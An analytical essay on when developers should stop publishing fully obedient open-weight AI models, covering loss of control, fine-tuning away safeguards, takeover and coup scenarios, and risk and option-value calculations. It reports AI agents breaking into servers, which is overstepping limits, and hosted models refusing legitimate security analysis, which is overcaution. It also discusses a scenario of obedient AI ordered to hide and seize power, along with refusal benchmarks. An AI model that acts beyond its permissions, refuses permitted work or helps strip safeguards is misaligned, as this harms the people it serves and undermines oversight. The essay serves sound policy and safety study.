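# Irreversible open-weight release and when to stop releasing fully obedient AI models

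## Open weights, obedient models and the argument for stopping early

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France have all published models this way, and companies, researchers and hobbyists build on them. Developers cannot recall the copies that other people hold. Some people conclude that developers should stop publishing models that do whatever their owner asks while such models are still some way short of dangerous. They argue that a developer who plans to stop once a model is dangerous will stop too late. Critics dispute this conclusion on several grounds.

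### What publishing weights means

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long calculation. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them over many examples, and their final values determine how the model behaves, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Adapting finished weights costs far less than training them, so anyone who downloads them gets most of the benefit of that spending.

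The alternative is a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests through a website or an API (a connection for other programs) and receive answers, but never the weights. In the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he said, while others let you take it home and do what you want with it.

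"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and retrain it, which is what matters for misuse. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*.

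A provider keeps five kinds of control over a hosted model and loses each of them over every downloaded copy:

- Monitoring. A host can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. Someone running a copy on their own hardware leaves the developer nothing to look at.
- Refusal. A host can put filters around the model that block dangerous requests and answers, on top of whatever the model itself declines to do. A developer can publish such filters alongside the weights, but the owner of a copy can simply switch them off.
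- Updates. A host repairs a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.
- Bans. A host can limit or close an account, as Anthropic did in 2026 with users whose requests could have supported biological weapons development. A downloaded copy has no account to close.
- Withdrawal. A host can take a model out of service altogether.

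*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate when a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

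Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that the control a developer loses by releasing weights is control over the downloaded copies. This matters because many developers both host a model and publish its weights. Such a developer can still ban a user from its own website, but the banned user can then download the file. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 accordingly treats the two channels separately, so approval for hosted access does not by itself authorise publishing the weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

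Access to a model can sometimes be limited after its weights are released. Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual bad actors, though not to motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. But Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA observed that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal takedown requests.

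Controls on hosted models also have gaps. Users trick these models into answering forbidden requests, and anyone who stole the weights would escape every control in the list, although as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft.

People on opposite sides of the policy debate agree that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but disagree about what follows from that. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions whose signatories include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, concedes this loss of control and adds that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, wrote days later that developers cannot withdraw weights after release.

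### Obedience and default safeguards

A fully obedient model carries out its owner's instructions and has no values or refusals that override them. The closest concept in the literature is the "intent-aligned" system, which does what the person in charge wants, whereas a "value-aligned" system acts on good values of its own. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argued that developers will probably build the first human-level systems to take orders, partly because that looks easier and partly because the people running the projects like power. Herd was worried about machines that can improve themselves without limit, but the argument about open weights doesn't require machines nearly that capable.

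Most published models have default safeguards, which are refusals and limits that the developer trained into them before release, so they are not fully obedient. If an owner has two equally capable models, one obedient and one with default safeguards, both will write a letter asking the landlord to repair the boiler. If the owner asks for emails that pose as a bank to trick pensioners out of their passwords, the obedient model will write them and the one with safeguards will refuse.

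The obedient model in this example has no bad intentions and no view about its task, and it does good work for well-meaning users. Refusals depend on a guess about the user's purpose, and the guess can be wrong. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, leading hosted models refused to help the company's investigators analyze the attack, apparently mistaking the analysis for an attack, so the investigators turned to open-weight models instead.

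In practice, there is little difference between the two kinds of model once the weights are public. A skilled owner can remove default safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. A reader of Herd's post complained that good values are not "sticky" either, and that anyone can strip them out of an open model without much harm to its abilities. If that is right, an argument about fully obedient models covers nearly every capable open-weight model, whatever its developer intended.

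A possible exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material because its developers filtered it out of the training data. Removing refusals would not give the model's owner that material, so the owner would have to teach it to the model. Obedience and capability are separate, so a completely obedient model that knows no virology is not much use to someone who wants to make a virus.

### The argument in five steps

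Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a newsletter commentary from December 2025, argues in brief that someone has to spot a dangerous capability before an open-weight release, because nobody can take the model back afterwards. The full argument has five steps.

1. A fully obedient model magnifies its owner's power, whatever the owner wants to do with it.
2. Above some level of capability, one ill-intentioned owner could use such a model to cause mass harm that existing defences would not stop.
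3. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model.
4. Developers measure imperfectly what a set of weights can do, and what the weights can do grows after release.
5. So the last fully obedient model to be published must fall below the dangerous level, with room to spare.

Steps 3 and 4 together make this an argument for stopping early. If developers could recall copies, a mistaken release would do harm only until the recall. Developers could also keep releasing models right up to the threshold, and stop there, if they could measure capability exactly and it did not change afterward.

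Step 1 is partly a claim about what holds attackers back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can presumably substitute for knowledge and technical skill more easily than for a laboratory. Experiments support the step if novices with a model succeed at tasks that novices without one fail. Evidence that materials or hands-on practice are the real obstacle weakens it. A safeguard that survived a determined owner's attempts to remove it would also weaken the step, because the argument would then apply only to models that developers had deliberately made obedient.

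The threshold in step 2, the dangerous level, is the capability at which even one ill-intentioned owner could cause mass harm that existing defences would not stop. It depends on the defences as much as on the model, so faster vaccines or better-patched software would raise it. Amodei's example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to deploy. The signatories of the open letter expect wide access to favour defenders in computer security, by letting them find and repair flaws. Any finding about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model bears on this step, and the answer may well differ between biology and software.

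Step 3 is the least disputed. How strictly it holds depends partly on how well takedowns and hardware costs keep altered models away from ordinary users.

Step 4 contains two claims, and evidence could support either one without the other. The first is that tests before release miss dangers. The most demanding test in use is worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains its own model as a hostile owner might, to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI ran this test on its gpt-oss models, and its researchers wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that they might have fallen short of the models' maximum capability, partly because their training sets were limited in size and variety. An outsider with better data could draw out more capability. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026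 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month Anthropic, which has every incentive to test its hosted models well, warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger with any confidence.

The other claim is that a model's capability grows after release. Later-elicited capability is ability already latent in the weights when the model is released, which better training methods or tools later bring out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, from creation, which extends that reach. Anyone with a copy of the weights can attempt both.

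Old weights can become more capable after release in a few known ways. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact, so a little more training can revive an ability that seemed to have gone. With models that reason step by step before answering, an owner can often get better results just by paying for more computing at the time of use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises this point against developers' current assessment methods. Large gains on old weights strengthen step 4. If most progress instead comes from training new models, and old weights stay about as capable as they were on release day, this half of the step is much weaker.

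Step 5 follows if the other four hold. It requires a safety margin, which is the gap between the most capable model released and the dangerous level. The margin has to cover capabilities that testers missed and those that owners will later draw out. It also has to exist before anyone has proof that it was needed. This is the most uncomfortable part of the argument because, as NTIA pointed out, the evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after the models are released.

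### Three replies

One reply is that withholding a model protects nobody because others will publish equivalents. This reply does not dispute steps 1 to 4, but it denies that one developer's restraint has the effect intended in step 5. It depends on the existence of a substitute, which is another model, obtained by any route, that serves an actor's purpose as well as the withheld one. It also relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small for a similar reason, but its researchers cautioned that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

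A different reply, aimed at step 4, is that open models trail the frontier, so developers will be warned when closed models reach the dangerous level first. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute put the lag between a closed model reaching a given capability and an open-weight model matching it at four to seven months for computer-attack skills. Developers would then not have to rely on testing the open model alone to see danger coming, but the warning helps only if someone recognises it and acts on it within the lag.

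The remaining reply is that stopping early harms research, competition, privacy and defence whether or not the danger ever comes. Even Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and critics of the closed laboratories, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect that safety rules would mainly entrench the largest companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Someone can accept the first four steps and still make this reply, because it concerns how much is lost to the margin in step 5 and how wide a margin is worth that loss. One proposed way to reduce the loss is a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have a model before its weights are published.

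## Why obedience matters more as models grow more capable

An obedient model that can do little adds little to what its owner could do alone. A malicious owner still has to find the skill, the helpers and the patience for anything ambitious. A more capable model supplies more of these, so the outcome depends more on what the owner wants. Seth Herd followed this thought to a grim conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*

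### Herd's argument about proliferation

Herd optimistically assumes that developers learn to build AI that reliably follows orders. The first group to build one at human level could then use it to stop anyone else from doing the same, by sabotaging rival projects and watching for new ones. Safety researchers call such a move a pivotal act. Herd doubts that the first group would try, since the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war. But if nobody tries, more and more people will have AI that can improve itself, and eventually one of them will order it to hide, build up its strength and take over.

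Herd describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. Everyone would do better if everyone held back, but whoever attacks first probably wins, and the losers get no chance to retaliate. Herd added in reply to readers that the worst person tends to move first, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction.

One reader objected that if the first attack wins outright, blocking all rivals can't be very hard, and a well-meaning group could do it. If blocking rivals is hard, the first attacker hasn't won anything lasting. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that good people may put it off until somebody worse does it. Herd also partly conceded the point, and predicted that the first groups to control such AI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the AI spreads, even if it is risky.

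The conclusions Herd added after the discussion are only a little more hopeful. Herd thought humanity could survive a handful of superhuman AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. The nearest precedent is the nuclear standoff, which has held so far with nine participants. No reader had suggested a way to live with many more superhuman AIs that Herd found workable. Herd hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely and use the time to build an AI with good values of its own.

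Publishing a model's weights increases the number of holders from a handful to everyone with the hardware to run it. Even if no holder could win control of the future, one of them might still cause mass harm, and that risk grows with the number of holders.

### A million owners

In an example with invented numbers, an obedient model has one million owners (N), each with a one-in-a-million chance (q) of attempting mass harm in a given year. An attempt using the model succeeds with probability s. The chance that a particular owner causes mass harm that year is qs, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − qs)^N, so the yearly risk that at least one does is 1 − (1 − qs)^N.

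| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 99% |

The owners have the same intentions in every row, and on average one of them makes an attempt each year. The yearly risk rises from about 0.1% to about 39% only because the model becomes more useful to the person making the attempt. If ten people held the model instead of a million, the yearly risk at s = 0.5 would be about 1 in 200,000.

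Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same kind of formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people are able to end it. If E people have that ability and each has a probability P of using it in a given year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. Even 10,000 capable people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year, would create a 1% risk of collapse within about ten years.

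The million-owner example assumes that owners are alike, that they act independently and that nobody defends against them. All three assumptions are false. Some make its estimate too high and others make it too low.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how to drop the assumption that every owner poses the same risk. As long as the individual chances are small, an owner with k times the usual risk counts as k owners. The overall risk therefore depends on the sum of the individual risks, and a few people may account for most of it. If an attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.5, a single owner who was certain to try would bring a 50% risk, more than the million owners in the example combined. Keeping the model from harmless owners doesn't reduce the risk, but a developer who publishes weights can't tell them from dangerous ones.

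Attackers' successes and failures are correlated because attackers copy one another and share the model's weaknesses. If the model gets one step of a recipe wrong, every attempt fails until someone finds and shares the correction, after which many may succeed. For the same average number of successes, this clustering makes disastrous years rarer but worse.

Defenders would use the same models to build defences, which would lower s. Sotos doubts that this will be enough in biology. Defenders have to detect the attack and identify the agent, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. That remedy may not work against another attack.

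The historical record is a poor guide to the remaining term, q. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and holds that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If so, we will learn how many there are only after s has risen. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and thinks the unskilled ones might gain most from AI that makes killing easier. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes the biosecurity experts Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who warn that this fixation on the lone attacker leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. In the formula, a well-funded group would count as a great many ordinary owners.

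### The case for obedience

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, shares Herd's premise but is much more hopeful about its consequences. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak wants AIs that follow the intent of their instructions in all situations and report faithfully on what they did and why. He doesn't think they need to love humanity or be unable to carry out harmful orders. On this view, an AI could cure cancer and still be a tool. Barak expects such tools to account for most of the world's AI computing for years or decades.

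Barak accepts that some AIs will obey bad people, but thinks the world can handle this if the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI goes to systems that obey responsible actors. People must also shift the advantage from attack to defence, for example by strengthening computer security and vaccine development before AI makes attacks easier. Barak suggests asking of any new application whether it would be stabilising if everyone had it, including adversaries. Barak also concedes that fast, wide deployment makes it easier for bad actors to get AI, and calls for overinvestment in safety to compensate.

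Barak doesn't discuss published weights, but the two conditions can be applied to them. A population like the million owners meets the first condition almost perfectly. In a typical year all but one of them use their copies harmlessly, so responsible people control nearly all the computing power, yet the risk at s = 0.5 is still 39%. Safety therefore depends on the second condition. A large majority of computing power helps where defenders can turn it into protection, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. It helps much less where a single release of a pathogen is enough to do the damage.

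A different hope is that many obedient AIs would keep one another in check. This fits the views of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he fears concentrated power and has proposed mandatory diffusion of technology. Buterin also wants to favour technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In an online exchange with Herd about Buterin's position, one participant imagined a hundred obedient AIs, held by most governments and perhaps some companies and rich individuals. Any one of them could in theory destroy everything, but the other ninety-nine would oppose it. Ideally none would have more than a fifth of the power, and because each could judge the others' strength, the weaker would give way without a war. Another participant expected the AIs to negotiate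 a merger, since war would waste resources they could share.

Herd thought a world where many people control capable, fully obedient AI models would last a few years at most. Herd argued that blowing things up is easier than building things that can withstand it, and that an attacker can hide or provoke two rivals into fighting each other. A bargain that rewards power may also leave nothing for people whom the strongest party could eliminate. Herd was unsure of this prediction and hoped it was wrong.

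In the hundred-AI proposal, ordinary people rent hosted models from many providers, with limits on the values they can give these models. Mutual deterrence works only if others can identify an attacker and the attacker fears retaliation. If someone runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, others may be unable to identify them, and they may not fear retaliation.

### Power in a few hands, power in everyone's

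Much of the disagreement comes from treating two dangers as one. A few people who control obedient AI can use it to seize power, but giving it to everyone lets anyone use it for destruction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reported that Amodei lists "misuse for seizing power" and "misuse for destruction" as separate risks.

Obedient AI is dangerous in a few hands because it could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. In 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where the democratic opposition was sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses this case to show how valuable disobedience can be. Barak shares the worry. Governments are unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak evidence of illegal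 spying, as Edward Snowden did, or disobey an order to launch a nuclear weapon.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, name three things that would make an AI-assisted coup more likely: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the capabilities a coup needs. Publishing weights most directly affects exclusive access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, raises a similar concern that an institution controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a release that narrows the gap between the powerful and everyone else can also make attackers more capable.

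Publishing a model's weights does less to address the risks of loyalty. Outsiders can search the weights for a secret allegiance, but it may be hard to find. A president who replaces soldiers with obedient machines needs control of the machines themselves, so it matters little who else has a copy of the model.

### Models that refuse

A developer could try to reduce both dangers by building models that aren't fully obedient. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI in charge of building up a new regiment, which a general tells it to make loyal to the general alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that follows any instruction its rules don't forbid might comply, while one with a different character would recognise the planned coup, refuse and alert others. Developers already take different approaches to such limits. In *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, Barak contrasts OpenAI's collection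 of principles and rules with Anthropic's attempt to describe what makes Claude what it is.

MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the main counterargument, that character won't make much difference. Competition may push developers towards maximally helpful AI that doesn't refuse requests in some military uses. People who really want power will ignore the AI's objections, divide the task into innocent-looking pieces or fine-tune the refusals away. MacAskill and Davidson add in a footnote that if open-weight models get close to the frontier, users could choose almost any character by fine-tuning.

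MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures leave developers a lot of freedom. There will probably be only a handful of leading companies, and constitutional crises are so rare that a model's behavior in one carries little commercial penalty. Early choices also shape what the public later expects, including whether it tolerates fine-tuning that removes ethical limits. Developers could also agree with governments, before a crisis, on what their AIs will refuse to do.

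This reply works better for hosted models. A general who has an equally capable open-weight model doesn't need the one that refuses, as long as retraining can remove the open model's built-in values. Publishing weights can therefore make a coup easier as well as harder. Refusals still offer some protection when the AI belongs to someone else. In another example from MacAskill and Davidson, a member of a doomsday cult orders DNA and laboratory equipment from several suppliers, and an AI that manages a company's logistics notices the pattern and contacts the authorities. The cultist can't strip the refusals from the company's model, as they could from one they had downloaded.

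In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, such as building a surveillance system to suppress protest, and found such refusals inconsistent. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When Hall asked for routine changes to software that was plainly part of an authoritarian project, all five complied almost every time, and a general would presumably have many such tasks to assign.

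*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of requests, many of them about ordinary rivalries at work or in business. The models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. The rate rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would. Across all the requests, individual models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. Some of the requests reflect legitimate ambitions, so a low refusal rate isn't always a failure.

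Refusals can also serve the people already in power. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Requests for help with mobilising people drew more refusals even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The difference between China and elsewhere also appeared in open-weight models, where any restriction in the weights is present in every copy. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested requests for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority or deserved an exception. Models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A fully obedient model might well be more useful to a dissident, but it would also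 be more useful to the secret police.

### Where the balance tips

At low capability, publishing weights may reduce the risk of a seizure of power by more than it increases the risk of mass harm. Suppose that publication lowered the yearly chance of a lasting seizure of power by half a percentage point, and that a seizure of power and an act of mass harm were equally bad. With the million owners, publication would then reduce the total risk until s reached about 0.005, and increase it after that. If would-be attackers were ten times rarer, the threshold would be about 0.05. Only the success that a release adds should count, so the threshold would be higher if attackers had good substitutes for the released model.

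Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, and the assumption of equal harm is also open to dispute. Herd thinks a permanent dictatorship is possible, which would make a seizure of power far worse than many kinds of attack.

There is some reason to think the balance between powerful and weak attackers could tip quickly. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete. They assume a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain is long, the attacker is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

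Suppose, for illustration, that one state laboratory completes each step with probability 0.9, and that a million amateurs each do so with probability 0.1. With seven steps, the laboratory succeeds 48% of the time, and there is only about a 10% chance that any amateur does. If a model reliably does two of those steps for its owner, five remain, and about ten amateurs succeed on average. Automating two steps could therefore turn a danger from states into a danger from everyone. In reality the steps differ in difficulty, and a model may speed up the easy ones without helping with the hardest.

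The danger from concentrated power also grows with capability, but it depends on different abilities than the danger from lone attackers. A coup requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials, while a lone attacker needs help with a pathogen or malware. Neither Herd nor Barak establishes which abilities will arrive first. If AI can help with pathogens first, publishing the weights becomes dangerous before there is much concentrated power for it to counteract. If AI can replace an army first, withholding the weights could strengthen whoever already controls the best models.

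## How irreversibility moves the stopping point

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to tell whether publishing a given model would do more good than harm. Some will become clearer as people study similar models and see what others do with them. Because developers can't take back published weights, they have a reason to wait for this information even if they don't mind taking risks. If they could take a release back, they might as well publish and find out. Economists studying wilderness preservation worked out how strong the reason to wait is.

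### The value of waiting

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to a paper that Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version with a tract of land. The owner can develop the land now, later or never, but can't restore it after building on it. The value of the wild land is uncertain now but will be known by the next period.

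One way to decide is to replace the unknown future value with its average and choose today. Fisher admits to having done this, along with generations of cost-benefit analysts. The better way is to count what the owner could do with the answer. The option value of waiting is the difference between two quantities:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over the possible futures. In the first term the owner learns the facts before picking the better course, while in the second the owner picks the course that looks better on average without learning them. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns the facts can always ignore them. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

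Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed a firm that must decide whether to sink money into a factory before it knows the future price of its product. Fisher showed that their model and the one about land are mathematically equivalent. Both require uncertainty, an irreversible act and a chance to learn more, which are the three conditions the OECD lists in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

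### A worked example

Suppose publishing a model brings a benefit b each period. With probability p the model is dangerous and also causes a loss l each period. Waiting one period reveals whether it is dangerous. In this invented example, b = 1, l = 10, and the model stays in use for n = 10 periods.

If the developer could withdraw the model, publishing a dangerous one would cause a net loss of 9 for one period, after which the developer would take it back. Waiting with a safe model forgoes one period's benefit, which is 1. Publishing is therefore better as long as the model is more than nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous, which means p must be below b/l, or 10%.

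If nobody can withdraw the model, the net loss of 9 recurs in all ten periods and totals 90. Waiting when the model is safe still loses only 1, so the limit on p drops to 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. In general, the limit is b/(nl − (n − 1)b).

At p = 5%, a developer who ignored the chance to learn would publish, since the benefit per period is 1 and the average loss is only 0.5. That gives an expected total of 5 over ten periods. A developer who waits one period has a 95% chance of nine good periods, for an expected total of 8.55. In Bernanke's terms, putting off the release loses 0.5, while the information is worth 4.05, which is 8.55 minus the 4.5 that a developer would expect after waiting one period and learning nothing.

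The lower limit depends entirely on that information. If waiting teaches nothing, the developer faces the same odds next period, so delay only throws away a period's benefit. The limit goes back to 10%, however permanent the release is. Partial information puts it somewhere in between. If a period of waiting exposes a dangerous model half the time, and never raises a false alarm, the limit is about 2%. If it exposes one in ten, the limit is about 5.5%. (*Who Does Withholding Delay?* handles permanence differently, by charging open release a one-time cost.)

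A developer probably won't learn much by just holding a model back for six months. Hosting it first would teach them more, as would paying outsiders to attack it or watching what people do with closed models of similar ability. The programmer antirez argues that much of this learning has already happened by the time of an open release, because developers test open models before publishing them and similarly capable models have usually been available through an API for some time. If that is right, waiting longer has little value, and the limit is closer to 10% than to 1%. But the public has mostly seen those hosted models with their safeguards on, so that experience is weaker evidence of what an owner can do with the weights after months of retraining.

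### What tests on release day can miss

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that further training could make a model of roughly GPT-4's level reason usefully at length before answering. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* (Nesov, 2024) considers how this could undermine outside testing of Llama 4, a larger open-weight model that Meta was expected to publish the following year. Testers would examine the model without o1-style training, which was not yet cheap or widely understood, and might well find it below every threshold they checked. A few months later the know-how would be public. Somebody would apply it to the published weights, and the model could then cross all of those thresholds. Meta could therefore justify publishing the model with outside evaluations and still not know what it would become capable of.

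Meta published Llama-3-405B in July 2024. By February 2025, retraining on only 1,000 worked examples was enough to make an ordinary model of that sort reason at length.

Irreversibility affects where developers can sensibly stop releasing models. In an online discussion of open models and loss of control, one participant proposed withholding any model that could do AI research unsupervised, which in practice meant stopping before models could copy themselves, acquire resources and adapt without human help. Another participant replied that this was insufficient because weights spread irreversibly as soon as they are published, but people can draw out latent abilities much later, perhaps only after the leading closed models acquire the same abilities. The second participant wanted to measure proliferation by training compute and perplexity.

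Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Both measures are useful because they describe the weights as released and don't depend on the skill of whoever is testing for dangerous abilities. They are also fairly predictable. In *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, a page of LessWrong comments, Nesov notes that the regular relationship between a model's scale and its performance holds best for loss, the prediction error from which perplexity is calculated.

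Nesov used compute in this way in the spring of 2025. Nesov estimated that training Meta's planned flagship, Llama 4 Behemoth, would take about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, only about 35% more than Llama-3-405B. A larger training run, which Nesov believed Meta had cancelled, would have taken about 3 × 10^26. Nesov concluded that the "irreversible proliferation of the still-unknown latent capabilities" of models at the larger scale was not yet imminent.

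Someone in the earlier discussion predicted that perplexity would never catch on in policy. They thought a compute limit might, but Llama 3 was already out. The remaining option was to stop releasing models once they could self-replicate, and hope that this point was still far enough from an AI takeover. Another problem with a compute limit is that it catches large harmless models and misses small ones trained very efficiently. Perplexity on ordinary text doesn't show which subjects a model knows, so a model that has never seen any virology could still score very well.

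It is also unclear how much untapped ability the weights have. Nesov discussed a paper that compared models before and after training to reason. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at a problem, but worse with a great many. Nesov inferred that such training might not take a model beyond what the version without it could already do in somewhere between 50 and 400 attempts. If so, testers could predict some later gains by giving a model hundreds of attempts at problems with checkable answers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Nesov's inference was clearly false for competitive programming, where OpenAI's o3 with 50 submissions beat o1 with 10,000. The comparison isn't clean, since Nesov believed o3 was built on a newer underlying model.

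Nesov expected the blind spots to grow as models get larger and to shrink as training methods improve, because testers can use the better methods too. A reader added that reasoning was unlikely to be the last such surprise. Even after testers routinely include reasoning in their tests, someone may find a way to give old weights a useful long-term memory or let them keep learning while in use.

### From a margin to a date

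A developer can turn these worries into a stopping point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test measures capability on a scale where 100 is the dangerous level. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and better methods will later add 10 points to any published model. The developer accepts a 5% chance that the model will end up above the dangerous level.

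The later gain lowers the highest safe measured score by 10 points. With errors of this kind, there is a 5% chance that the true score exceeds the measured one by more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.2 points. The highest safe measured score is therefore 100 − 10 − 8.2 = 81.8. If the developer's models improve by 2 points a month, the developer must stop publishing new ones about nine months before their measured scores reach 100.

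| Assumptions | Highest safe score | Months before 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| No measurement error | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| No later gain | 91.8 | 4.1 |
| Accepted risk of 1% | 78.4 | 10.8 |
| Later gain averages 10, with a standard deviation of 10 | 71.6 | 14.2 |

In the last row, uncertainty about the size of the later gain requires about as much margin as the gain itself. Better tests would help, but even a perfect test of today's abilities would leave a five-month gap.

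The earlier example suggests how much risk to accept. A developer who could recall a model might tolerate a 10% chance of danger and withdraw the model when later gains appeared. That developer could publish up to a score of 93.6, about three months before scores reach 100. If recall is impossible and waiting is fully informative, the accepted risk falls to 1.1% and the developer has to allow for the later gains in advance. This lowers the limit to 78.5, almost eleven months before scores reach 100. The tests and the model are the same in both cases, so irreversibility accounts for the extra seven and a half months.

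These limits apply to a single release. If ten developers each published a model that scored 81.8, and their errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one model would end up above the dangerous level. To bring the combined risk back to 5%, each developer would have to stop at a score of about 77.

A model that is withheld now could become safe to publish later, but only if defences improve. For example, if vaccines and software repairs raised the score at which models become dangerous by one point a month, a model that scored 90 would become safe to publish after about eight months.

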